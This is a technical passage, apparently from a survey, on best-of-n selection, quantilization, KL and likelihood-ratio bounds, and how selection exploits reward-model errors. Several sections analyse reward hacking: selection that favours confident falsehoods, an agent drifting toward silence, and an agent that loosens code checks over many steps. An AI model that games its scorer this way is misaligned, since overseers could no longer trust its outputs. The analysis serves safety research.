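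*When to use quantilization* explains why the largest ratio is the right quantity to limit. Suppose the designers know that the trusted distribution does little harm on average, but not which actions are harmful. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the optimizer raised by the largest factor. The largest likelihood ratio, not the KL divergence, therefore determines the worst-case harm. By this measure, the worst case for the 27% distribution is over 4,000 times as bad as for best-of-64.

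With sampling until acceptance, every released response has the same likelihood ratio relative to the base model, so the KL divergence fully determines that ratio. At 3.17 nats the ratio is 24, so a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model can rise to at most 0.0024%.

### Heavy-tailed scorer errors

In the 27% example, we assumed the worst about which response gains probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what a KL limit guarantees about true reward when the scorer's errors are more ordinary. It defines the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and finds that the guarantee depends on how often extreme errors occur.

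A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Formally, e^(tx) times that chance goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Log-normal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, as are financial returns. A distribution is *light-tailed* if some decaying exponential bounds its tail, as with the normal distribution. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

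Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the fixed model, there are distributions with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction has three steps:

1. Pick a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c, keeping their relative proportions.
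3. Scale down all other responses evenly to make room.

The boosted responses score at least t and appear c/t of the time, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P was their original probability. With heavy tails, log(1/P) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, log(1/P) grows in proportion to t, and the divergence stays near a fixed value.

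For example, suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, which gives an average score of 1.5. Raising the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of scoring above a million to 1 in 100,000 also increases the average to about 16.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

Kwa and colleagues show that a tiny KL divergence cannot change the average of a light-tailed quantity much. If true reward is light-tailed, it therefore ends up no higher than the fixed model's while proxy reward goes to infinity, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. They show that distributions with this outcome exist within a KL limit, but whether fine-tuning finds them depends on the details of training.

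Best-of-n cannot produce these distributions. In the numerical example, the likelihood ratio of the boosted responses is ten million in the first case and ten trillion in the second, whereas the ratio under best-of-n never exceeds n. On the same scores, best-of-64 has an average score of only about 5.4. Its divergence also cannot approach zero when n is at least 2, because even best-of-2 has a divergence of about 0.19 nats for long, varied responses.

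A second theorem of theirs does apply to selection. It covers keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as sampling until acceptance does, and raising that threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the true reward, and its tail is both slightly heavier than the basic definition requires and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, then the average true reward of the accepted responses falls back to the fixed model's average. Almost all responses with very high proxy rewards are then ordinary responses with huge errors.

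The result also applies to best-of-n because, without ties, best-of-n is equivalent to sampling until a response scores above a random threshold. The threshold is the second-highest score among the n draws. Given that score, the selected response is a random draw from the fixed model's responses that score higher. The threshold rises with n, so with such errors, a very large n does not improve true reward, even though it requires n samples. Compressing the scores to remove their heavy tail can help in fine-tuning, but it would not change this result because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

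Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee higher true reward either. If the errors are independent of true reward and have very light tails, and true reward has no upper limit, then average true reward rises without limit as the threshold does. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors depend on true reward. True reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact except on mediocre responses, whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average. On those, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. At very high thresholds, almost every response that passes is a mediocre one with a large error, and average true reward returns to zero.

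Kwa and colleagues examined whether rewards are heavy-tailed in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated at temperature one. The rewards for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens looked similar, while Starling's were ambiguous.

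Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, but Llama's probability of writing it was around e^(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

This is reassuring about these two scorers, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving them. The extreme tail hardly matters for best-of-n at moderate n, though. The chance that any of 64 draws lands in the top 1 in 16,000 is only 0.4%, so 16,000 samples cover nearly all of the range that best-of-64 uses on similar outputs. The independence assumption is a bigger worry, and Kwa and colleagues themselves think real reward models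 violate it.

### Long tasks and repeated selection

An AI agent may apply best-of-n at every step of a task, for example by drawing 16 candidate actions, carrying out the best and repeating. The KL bounds for the steps then add, as they do for best-of-n on pieces of text, and the likelihood-ratio bounds multiply. At n = 16, the bounds are 1.84 nats and a ratio of 16 per step, so over fifty steps they grow to about 92 nats and a ratio of 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A ratio bound that large gives no protection at any realistic base probability.

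This can happen with a simple scorer error. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the fixed model has an even chance of making a small bad change, such as slightly loosening a code check. Together the 50 changes cause harm, though no single one does. The fixed model makes all 50 with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. If the scorer rates the bad change slightly higher at each step, best-of-16 makes it unless all 16 candidates avoid it. It therefore makes all 50 changes with probability 99.9%. Applying best-of-16 once, to complete runs, could raise the probability to at most 16 in 10¹⁵.

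A useful guarantee survives if harm is rare at every step, whatever came before. Let ε be an upper limit on the chance that the fixed model's next action is harmful, given any history the agent could reach. Each selection then picks a harmful action with probability at most nε, and the chance of any harmful action in T steps is at most

1 − (1−ε)^(nT) ≤ nTε

With ε at one in a million, n = 16 and T = 50, this is 0.08%, and it now grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

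The condition "whatever came before" is hard to meet. Selection changes the history as well as the next action, and it can lead the agent into untested situations that the fixed model would rarely reach. If harm is rare only in typical situations, the guarantee fails. The guarantee also requires that each harm come from an identifiable action, and the 50 small changes do not meet that requirement.

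The silent teacher is an example of a changed history, since after its first empty replies, later ones added little KL divergence. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the 10-nat agent's empty replies stayed about as frequent and the 20-nat agent's became more frequent, even though the divergence per token had fallen. They advise practitioners to count total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

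### How harmless is the fixed model?

These bounds are all relative to the fixed model. If the model gives a harmful response to a prompt 20% of the time, best-of-64 could return a harmful response with probability as high as 1 − 0.8⁶⁴, which is above 99.9999%. A good scorer may still reduce the harm, but that protection comes from the scorer, not from staying close to the fixed model.

*Embedded Agency (2019)* compares picking at random from a large trusted set to picking an apple from a heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. It then raises the problem of how to estimate the expected error. For best-of-n, this means estimating p, the probability that a single sampled response is harmful, and testing gives only a loose upper limit. If 10,000 sampled responses include no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3 in 10,000. With p at that limit, best-of-64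 could return a harmful response 1.9% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million samples with no harmful responses. The samples would also have to come from the kinds of prompts that the system will receive in use, because p can be far higher on prompts that an attacker writes.

A small KL divergence from a model trained to imitate trustworthy people doesn't guarantee that an agent will act as they would. Cohen and colleagues point out that even an ideal imitator must give some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because in a new situation its data can't rule them out. This applies especially to simple behaviors, such as silence. A divergence of 10 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, was enough to move their agent a good way toward silence. Yet they think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in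 Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking.

A small KL divergence in one comparison also doesn't guarantee a small one in another. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 tries. The demonstrators' KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, but the imitator's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, and best-of-64 on the imitator could take the action 6% of the time.

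As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to request help from a human. With high probability, it then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. Best-of-n on such a model would take any action at most n times as often as the demonstrators would, and would never take an action that they never take. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

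The ratio bound also limits how much selection can improve a bad model. If only one in 1,000 of the model's responses is acceptable, best-of-64 returns an acceptable one at most 6.2% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

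## How many samples a rarely produced output requires

When only one in 1,000 of the fixed model's responses is acceptable, finding one with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 draws, even with a perfect scorer. The cost is inversely proportional to the acceptance probability p, and p often shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer. Suppose from here on that the scorer never errs, so that only cost is at issue. (With a real scorer, a long search also gives bad responses more chances to pass.)

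### Waiting for an acceptable draw

If each draw is accepted with probability p, sampling until acceptance takes 1/p draws on average. This average, W, includes the first draw and, if that draw fails, another W draws on average. The first draw fails with probability 1−p, so W = 1 + (1−p)·W, which gives W = 1/p.

Many searches take much longer than average. All n draws fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so succeeding with probability 1−δ requires

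n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1−p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

An output with probability p = 0.0001 per draw takes 10,000 draws to find on average, but 37% of searches have not found it by then. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 30,000 draws, and 99.9% takes about 69,000. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore little more than doubles the number of draws, whereas an output ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. Earlier failures do not shorten the remaining wait, which still averages 10,000 draws after 30,000 failures.

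Best-of-n generates all n responses even if the first is acceptable. At p = 0.0001, sampling until acceptance with a limit of 30,000 tries succeeds as often as best-of-30,000 but stops after about 9,500 draws on average, about a third as many. Best-of-n has the advantage that all its draws can run at once.

Majority voting does worse than best-of-n when correct answers are rare. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Δ, the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the runner-up. When the correct answer is the most likely one, best-of-n with a perfect scorer needs on the order of 1/Δ draws, and voting needs on the order of 1/Δ². When a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, more draws make voting more likely to choose a wrong answer, but best-of-n with the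 same scorer still succeeds with probability 1 − δ after about ln(1/δ)/p draws, where p is the probability that a single draw is correct.

### From nats to draws

Sampling until an output is accepted restricts the model to acceptable outputs. If each draw is acceptable with probability p, the restricted distribution has a KL divergence K of exactly ln(1/p) from the fixed model, so the average number of draws, 1/p, equals e^K. Any other distribution that produces only acceptable outputs is further from the fixed model, because its divergence is ln(1/p) plus its divergence from the restricted distribution.

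| Divergence K (nats) | Acceptance probability | Average draws | Draws for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 |
| 4.6 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 |
| 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 13.8 | 1 in a million | 1 million | about 3 million |
| 20.7 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | about 3 billion |

Because n draws can move the distribution by at most log n nats, moving it K nats takes at least e^K draws. The 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed their fine-tuned teacher would correspond to about 485 million sampled conversations for each one delivered. Fine-tuning can reach such distant outputs without drawing that many samples per answer because it changes the distribution that the samples come from.

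### Targets with unequal likelihood ratios

The e^K law is exact when the target raises every acceptable response by the same factor. Other targets, such as the exponentially tilted distribution, raise some responses more than others. Rejection sampling in its original form, which John von Neumann published in 1951, can reproduce such a target q exactly:

1. Find a number M at least as large as the highest likelihood ratio, q(y)/π(y).
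2. Draw a response y from the fixed model.
3. Accept it with probability q(y) / (M·π(y)). Otherwise discard it and draw again.

Each draw passes with probability 1/M, so getting an accepted output takes M draws on average. If the target is the fixed model restricted to acceptable outputs, M is 1/p and the procedure amounts to sampling until an acceptable output appears. For an uneven target, M is larger than e^K. On the Australian prompt, the tilted distribution with a divergence of 0.59 nats raises the probability of the confident falsehood about Sydney from 5% to 24%, so M is 4.8, while e^0.59 is 1.8.

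If M is infinite or impractically large, a sampler can only approximate the target. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how many draws this takes. They measure error by total variation distance, so an error of 0.05 means that the probability of any set of responses differs by at most 5 percentage points between the target and the approximation.

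For a target with KL divergence D from the fixed model and a permitted distance ε, they prove two bounds:

- About e^(4D/ε) draws, times a factor that grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, are enough for every such target.
- For ε up to 1/4 and D above about 0.31 nats, some targets need at least ½·e^(D/(2ε)) draws.

Both bounds are exponential in D/ε, but their exponents differ by a factor of eight, so the actual numbers are far apart. Halving the permitted error roughly squares the number of samples required.

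The upper bound comes from a modified rejection sampler that ignores every response whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff M. If the KL divergence is at most D, the target puts at most 2D/ln(M/2) of its probability on those responses. This bound falls slowly as M rises, so a small error requires an exponentially large cutoff.

The lower bound is so high because a target can depend on outputs that the fixed model rarely produces. Suppose the target produces a certain kind of response 10% of the time, the model produces it 1.76 times in a million, and the two agree on the proportions of everything else. The divergence is only 1 nat. But getting within 0.05 of the target requires producing that kind of response at least 5% of the time, and it takes about 29,000 draws to have a 5% chance of seeing even one.

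A better selection rule cannot avoid the need for this many samples. Block and Polyanskiy allow the rule to use all n draws in any way and to depend on the target distribution. The rule must still return one of the draws, so, like best-of-n, it can make no response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. If the target gives a set of responses more than n times its original probability, the rule's probability for that set must fall short of the target's by at least the excess. Reducing the number of samples therefore requires changing how the candidates are generated.

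### Where small probabilities come from

Long tasks make p small even when the model is good at every part of them. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and each step is acceptable with probability 0.95 if all the earlier ones were. The whole response is then acceptable with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035, so getting an acceptable one takes about 28,500 full draws on average, or about 5.7 million steps.

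| Chance that each step is acceptable | Chance that all 200 are | Average full draws | Average step draws, selecting at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | 7.5 | 202 |
| 0.98 | 1.8% | 57 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 0.0035% | 28,500 | 211 |
| 0.90 | 0.00000007% | 1.4 billion | 222 |

Doubling the length squares the number of full draws. At 0.95 per step, a 400-step task would take about 800 million.

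Real steps are rarely independent, so the average accuracy per step can be a poor guide to p. Suppose half of all responses begin with a sound plan and get each step right with probability 0.99, while the other half begin with a poor plan and get each step right with probability 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but p is about 0.067, so it takes about 15 draws on average to get a success. Nearly all the successes come from the responses with a sound plan.

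### Selecting step by step

If the program checks each step before continuing and redraws only the step that failed, the expected number of draws no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each of the 200 steps takes 1/0.95 draws on average, for a total of about 211 step draws. This takes fewer draws because the program keeps the good beginning of a response instead of discarding it along with the first mistake.

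*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for an extreme case. The model writes a string of D random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the all-zeros string is acceptable. Redrawing the whole string until it is acceptable takes 2^D·D token draws on average, while redrawing each token until it is 0 takes 2D. For D = 20, the averages are about 21 million draws and 40 draws.

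Like best-of-n applied piece by piece, this method needs a scorer that can judge partial responses. In the theory of Botta and colleagues, this scorer is a *process verifier*, which passes a partial response exactly when some continuation would make it acceptable. A test suite cannot determine this for half a program, and a proof checker can confirm that the first ten lines of a proof are valid but not that they can be extended to a complete proof.

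Without a process verifier, some problems are exponentially hard for every algorithm. Botta and colleagues construct a model that writes D binary digits and a task that accepts only strings with an even number of ones. The model chooses the first D−1 digits at random, then picks the last digit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix. An algorithm that doesn't know the prefix can only search for it among 2^(D−1) possibilities. They also show that generation can be computationally intractable (NP-hard) even when the model is completely random and checking a finished answer is easy. These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may provide more clues during generation.

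Even a perfect process verifier can change the proportions among acceptable outputs. For example, if a model generates two binary digits by fair coin flips and at least one must be 0, sampling complete strings until one is accepted returns 00, 01 and 10 equally often. Checking each digit as it is generated allows either first digit, since a 0 can still follow a 1, but allows only a 0 after a 1. This method returns 10 half the time and 00 and 01 a quarter of the time each. The difference hardly matters when one valid proof is enough, but it matters when the aim is to exclude unacceptable outputs and otherwise preserve the fixed model's behavior.

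A more informative scorer avoids the distortion. For a pass-or-fail task, it estimates the probability that the fixed model would finish a partial response acceptably, and the program accepts each new step in proportion to that estimate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reproduces the restricted distribution when the estimates are exact. The amount of sampling required then depends on the number of steps times the largest likelihood ratio of a single step, instead of the largest ratio of a whole response.

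Exact estimates usually take too much computation, and small errors can build up. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with c forbidden. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every partial string ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, each letter of the output is an a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. Every output is still acceptable because none contains a c, but the total variation distance from the correct distribution, which can be at most 1, is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000.

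To address this, their algorithm, VGB, sometimes erases the latest step instead of adding another, with probabilities that depend on the model and the scorer. If the scorer rates finished responses correctly, VGB's finished responses follow the target distribution given enough moves, even when the scores of unfinished ones are somewhat wrong. Botta and colleagues tested backtracking with the code model CodeLlama and a trained verifier, and found that erasing the last few tokens after a rejection improved both accuracy and efficiency when generating test cases for Python functions.

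Applying best-of-n piece by piece is a milder form of stepwise selection. Beirami and colleagues note that it generally reaches trade-offs between score and divergence similar to those of ordinary best-of-n, with an n about ten times smaller.

Selecting at each step requires few samples because small increases in likelihood multiply across steps, which also weakens the likelihood-ratio guarantee. In the 200-step example, each selection makes an acceptable step only about 1.05 times as likely, but over 200 steps these factors multiply to 28,500. A scorer with the wrong preferences could shift the model's outputs just as far with the same number of samples.

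### Stopping early and changing the prompt

*Speculative rejection*, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024 to speed up best-of-n, stops generating candidates whose partial responses score badly. This saves the computation needed to finish them but does not make an attempt more likely to succeed. If the program in the 200-step example abandons each response at its first bad step, an attempt lasts 20 steps on average instead of 200, and the total falls from 5.7 million steps to about 570,000. The search still needs about 28,500 attempts because each one starts from the beginning.

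The method also assumes that a low early score predicts a low final score. It may therefore stop an essay that opens badly but would have recovered, or a proof that first tries a dead end, before the scorer would have approved it.

A better prompt can reduce the number of samples far more. If added instructions raise the chance of an acceptable step from 0.95 to 0.98, the average number of full draws falls from 28,500 to 57. But someone has to find such a prompt, and changing the prompt also changes the distribution that the bounds refer to. If the new prompt makes a harmful response 100 times as likely, best-of-n can multiply that higher probability by up to n.

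The program can also use *self-correction*, which puts the model's previous responses and their scores in the prompt before each new attempt. The draws are then no longer independent, and p can rise during the search. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitably constructed transformer (the architecture behind most language models) can use such feedback to learn which of several built-in experts suits the task. Ordinary trained models may not do this.

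*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model could submit many answers to the same task. In one condition it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A task counted as solved if any submission was correct.

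On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard expert questions, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback made a smaller difference on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 against 12.7 points) and had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. It also did not reliably reduce the number of tries that successful runs needed. Feedback may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the models searching, and less by making each new answer more likely to be right.

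### Repeated sampling in practice

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from models that are now old, and measured how often at least one was correct. The share of problems solved within k draws is known as pass@k. (Brown and colleagues also call it coverage, a word that other papers use for how much probability a model already gives to good responses.)

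Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. Repeated sampling also saved money on a set of real software issues, where five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

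These gains are large, but much smaller than they would have been if every problem had the average pass rate. At 0.02% per draw, 10,000 draws would have solved about 86% of the programming problems. The average combined a few problems that Gemma could sometimes solve with many that it almost never could.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the shape of the resulting curves. On a single problem, the chance of still having no solution after k draws is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. Averaged over a benchmark, however, performance often follows a power law:

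−log(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

When most problems are solved, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. That share then falls by the same factor each time k doubles, which is much slower than exponential decay.

Suppose a benchmark's pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A problem with pass rate p remains unsolved after k draws with probability (1−p)^k, which averages 1/(k+1) across the benchmark. On average, 10% of problems therefore remain unsolved after 9 draws, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem had a pass rate of one half instead, 10 draws would leave only about 0.1% unsolved.

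After k draws, most problems with pass rates well above 1/k have been solved at least once, and most with rates well below 1/k have not. How fast the unsolved share falls therefore depends on how many problems are very hard. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of pass rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls as a power law in k with exponent b. Under mild conditions the converse also holds. When b is small, more of the problems have pass rates near zero, and progress is slow. At b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many draws.

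They checked this explanation against Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more samples, and the distribution of pass rates had the predicted tail. This is good evidence for the explanation on that benchmark. If a benchmark's hardest problem had a pass rate of 1%, its average failure rate would eventually fall exponentially, because it would have no such tail.

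When b is 1 or less, the average of 1/p over the distribution is infinite, so a service that samples every prompt until an output is accepted could use almost all its compute on a few prompts. Limiting the number of tries prevents this.

Later work uses the power law for planning. According to *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), Kazdan and colleagues (2025) predict pass@k at large k from a model of how pass rates vary between questions, and give harder questions more samples. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the power law to a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and training data, so the calculation also includes the number of samples.

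More recently, McFadyen and colleagues held the total token budget constant and compared one long attempt with ten independent attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any one succeeded, which again assumes a perfect way to pick the successful one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
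| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting a token budget among several attempts allows more draws but can lower p, the chance that each one succeeds, because a short attempt may run out of tokens. If one long attempt solves a problem 60% of the time, ten short ones do better only if each succeeds more than about 9% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, this took more than 9 million tokens.

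On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only twelve problems. This fits the 200-step calculation, since a model that can correct its own mistakes within one long attempt gets some of the benefit of stepwise selection without an outside scorer.

### Rare or impossible

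A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can in principle produce any text. Brown and colleagues point out that such a model would solve every problem with unlimited samples. Common sampling settings, however, give some tokens zero probability. *Top-k sampling*, for example, keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the kept tokens' probabilities to add to 1. (This k is unrelated to the k in pass@k.) Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use k = 40 with models such as Llama 1, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the only acceptable response needs the 41st most likely token at even one step, its probability under this setting is zero, and no number of draws will produce it.

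Truncation can also make acceptable outputs more common. If the bad 5% at every step of the 200-step task were all tokens outside the top 40, top-k sampling with k = 40 would remove them and every response would be acceptable. An operator planning a long search therefore needs to know whether the missing output depends on unlikely tokens. If it does, the operator has to turn truncation off, even though this lets in more bad tokens.

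Samples alone cannot show whether an output is very rare or impossible. If the pass rate is 1/n, all n draws fail about 37% of the time. If it is a tenth of that, they all fail about 90% of the time, and if it is zero, they always fail. So n failures in a row would be unsurprising in all three cases. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, no Pythia model solved any programming problem in 10,000 draws per problem. A problem could still have had a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, and another 300,000 draws would then probably have solved it.

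Estimating a small p takes many more draws than finding one success. The typical relative error of an estimate from n draws is about 1/√(np), so a 10% error requires roughly 100/p draws. For p = 0.001, this is 100,000 draws, the number Cooper and colleagues give for a reliable estimate. At the same p, about 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Given an acceptable response and access to the model's token probabilities, one pass through the model gives the exact chance of producing that response, without any sampling. Cooper and colleagues did this for a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found that Llama 1 13B continued it word for word with probability 0.143, or about one time in seven.

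The result is a lower limit on p, because other wordings may also be acceptable. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 50-token text has more than 10¹² variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Cooper and colleagues search for the most likely variants and add up their probabilities. In one test, the total was about 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, and the search took roughly as much computation as generating 20 samples.

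A model can write a correct solution to an open-ended problem in so many ways that even the best-known solution may have a tiny probability while p is large. Even so, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that the average probability of a reference solution over a set of school mathematics problems predicted the Pythia models' pass rates for up to 10,000 draws. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on training compute, but slightly worse for large numbers of draws. They are for the average over a benchmark, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how long a search on one particular prompt will take.

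## How selection exploits a scorer's errors

The sample counts in the previous section assumed a scorer that never errs. Real scorers rate some responses too high and others too low, and best-of-n favors the ones they rate too high. Even if a scorer's errors average zero over all the model's responses, it will usually overrate the winning response. More samples can also make the winner worse, depending on which responses the scorer gets wrong.

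### The winner's curse

Suppose true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average proxy reward of about √2 × 2.51, or 3.5. True reward and noise have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the response's true reward averages about 1.8.

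*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which every bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bid tends to come from someone who estimated too high, so the winner overpays, which economists call the *winner's curse*.

| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect scorer |
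|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As n grows, the winning score overestimates the response's true reward by more, but the true reward also rises. The top-scoring response is still the best choice available. Because of the noise, it takes about 3,000 draws with this scorer to match 100 draws with a perfect one.

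Even with larger noise of this kind, true reward rises on average with every extra draw, and only a different kind of error would make it fall. If the noise has variance σ² and true reward has variance 1, the winner's true reward is on average a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of its proxy score. With a noise standard deviation of 3, the best of 100 has an average proxy score of 7.9 and an average true reward of 0.8.

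### Errors that make true reward fall

The percentile scale shows which errors are dangerous. Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u of the proxy score. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

∫₀¹ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Raising n makes the selected response more likely to come from the top percentiles of the scorer's ratings. If expected true reward keeps rising with percentile, as it does when the scorer's errors are independent normal noise, more draws always increase it. If it drops at the highest percentiles, more draws will eventually reduce it. Heavy-tailed errors can cause such a drop even when they are independent of true reward, and so can a scorer that overrates one unusual kind of response.

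On the Australian prompt, the top-scoring response is confident but false. The share of correct answers peaks at 72% at four or five draws, then falls toward zero as the number of draws grows.

A much rarer error has the same effect at larger n. Suppose one response in 1,000 is odd in a way that the scorer's training never covered. The scorer gives it the highest possible score, but its true reward is 0. The scorer ranks all other responses perfectly, and their true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n avoids the odd responses only if none of the n draws is odd, so its average true reward is

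0.999ⁿ · n/(n+1).

The expected quality of the selected response is 0.50 for a single draw and peaks at 0.94 with 31 draws. It falls to 0.90 at n = 100, 0.37 at n = 1,000 and less than 0.01 at n = 5,000. A developer who checked 100 random responses by hand would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong with this scorer.

Near the peak, the shortfall from a perfect result is roughly 1/n + n/1,000. The 1/n term comes from drawing too few responses to find a very good one, and the n/1,000 term is the chance of drawing an odd one. Their sum is smallest when n is about √1,000, or 32. If only one response in a million were odd, the best n would be about 1,000.

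### A bound on the shortfall

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a similar trade-off for any scorer with a limited average error. (This is a different group from the one that compared best-of-n with majority voting.) They measure *regret*, the amount by which the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of that of a better policy π\* chosen for comparison. Their bound is

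regret ≲ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N·ε²)

where

- R is the maximum reward, with both rewards between 0 and R and R at least 1;
- ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the fixed model's responses to the prompt, at most 1;
- C is the coverage coefficient, the average likelihood ratio of π\* to the fixed model over responses drawn from π\*.

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The bound holds once N exceeds a constant times C · log(R/ε). A large C means poor coverage, in that the fixed model rarely produces what π\* would. If π\* is the fixed model restricted to acceptable outputs, which it produces with probability p, then C = 1/p.

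The C/N term in the regret bound accounts for not having sampled enough good responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The scorer's errors contribute the √(N·ε²) term, which grows with N. With ε = 0.01, this error term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000. If R = 1, regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so by N = 10,000 the bound no longer limits it.

The square root comes from the limit on the likelihood ratio. The average error on selected responses equals the average of the error times the likelihood ratio over the fixed model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average squared ratio. Since the ratio averages 1 and never exceeds N, the average squared ratio is at most N, which gives ε·√N.

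Mean squared error is a poor guide to which n is safe, because it does not show how the errors are distributed across responses. If a scorer is off by 0.01 on every response, its root mean squared error ε is 0.01, and best-of-n never chooses a response more than 0.02 worse than the best one drawn. A scorer that overrates one response in 10,000 by a full point and is exact on the rest has the same ε. If its mistakes get the top scores, best-of-10,000 selects one of them 63% of the time.

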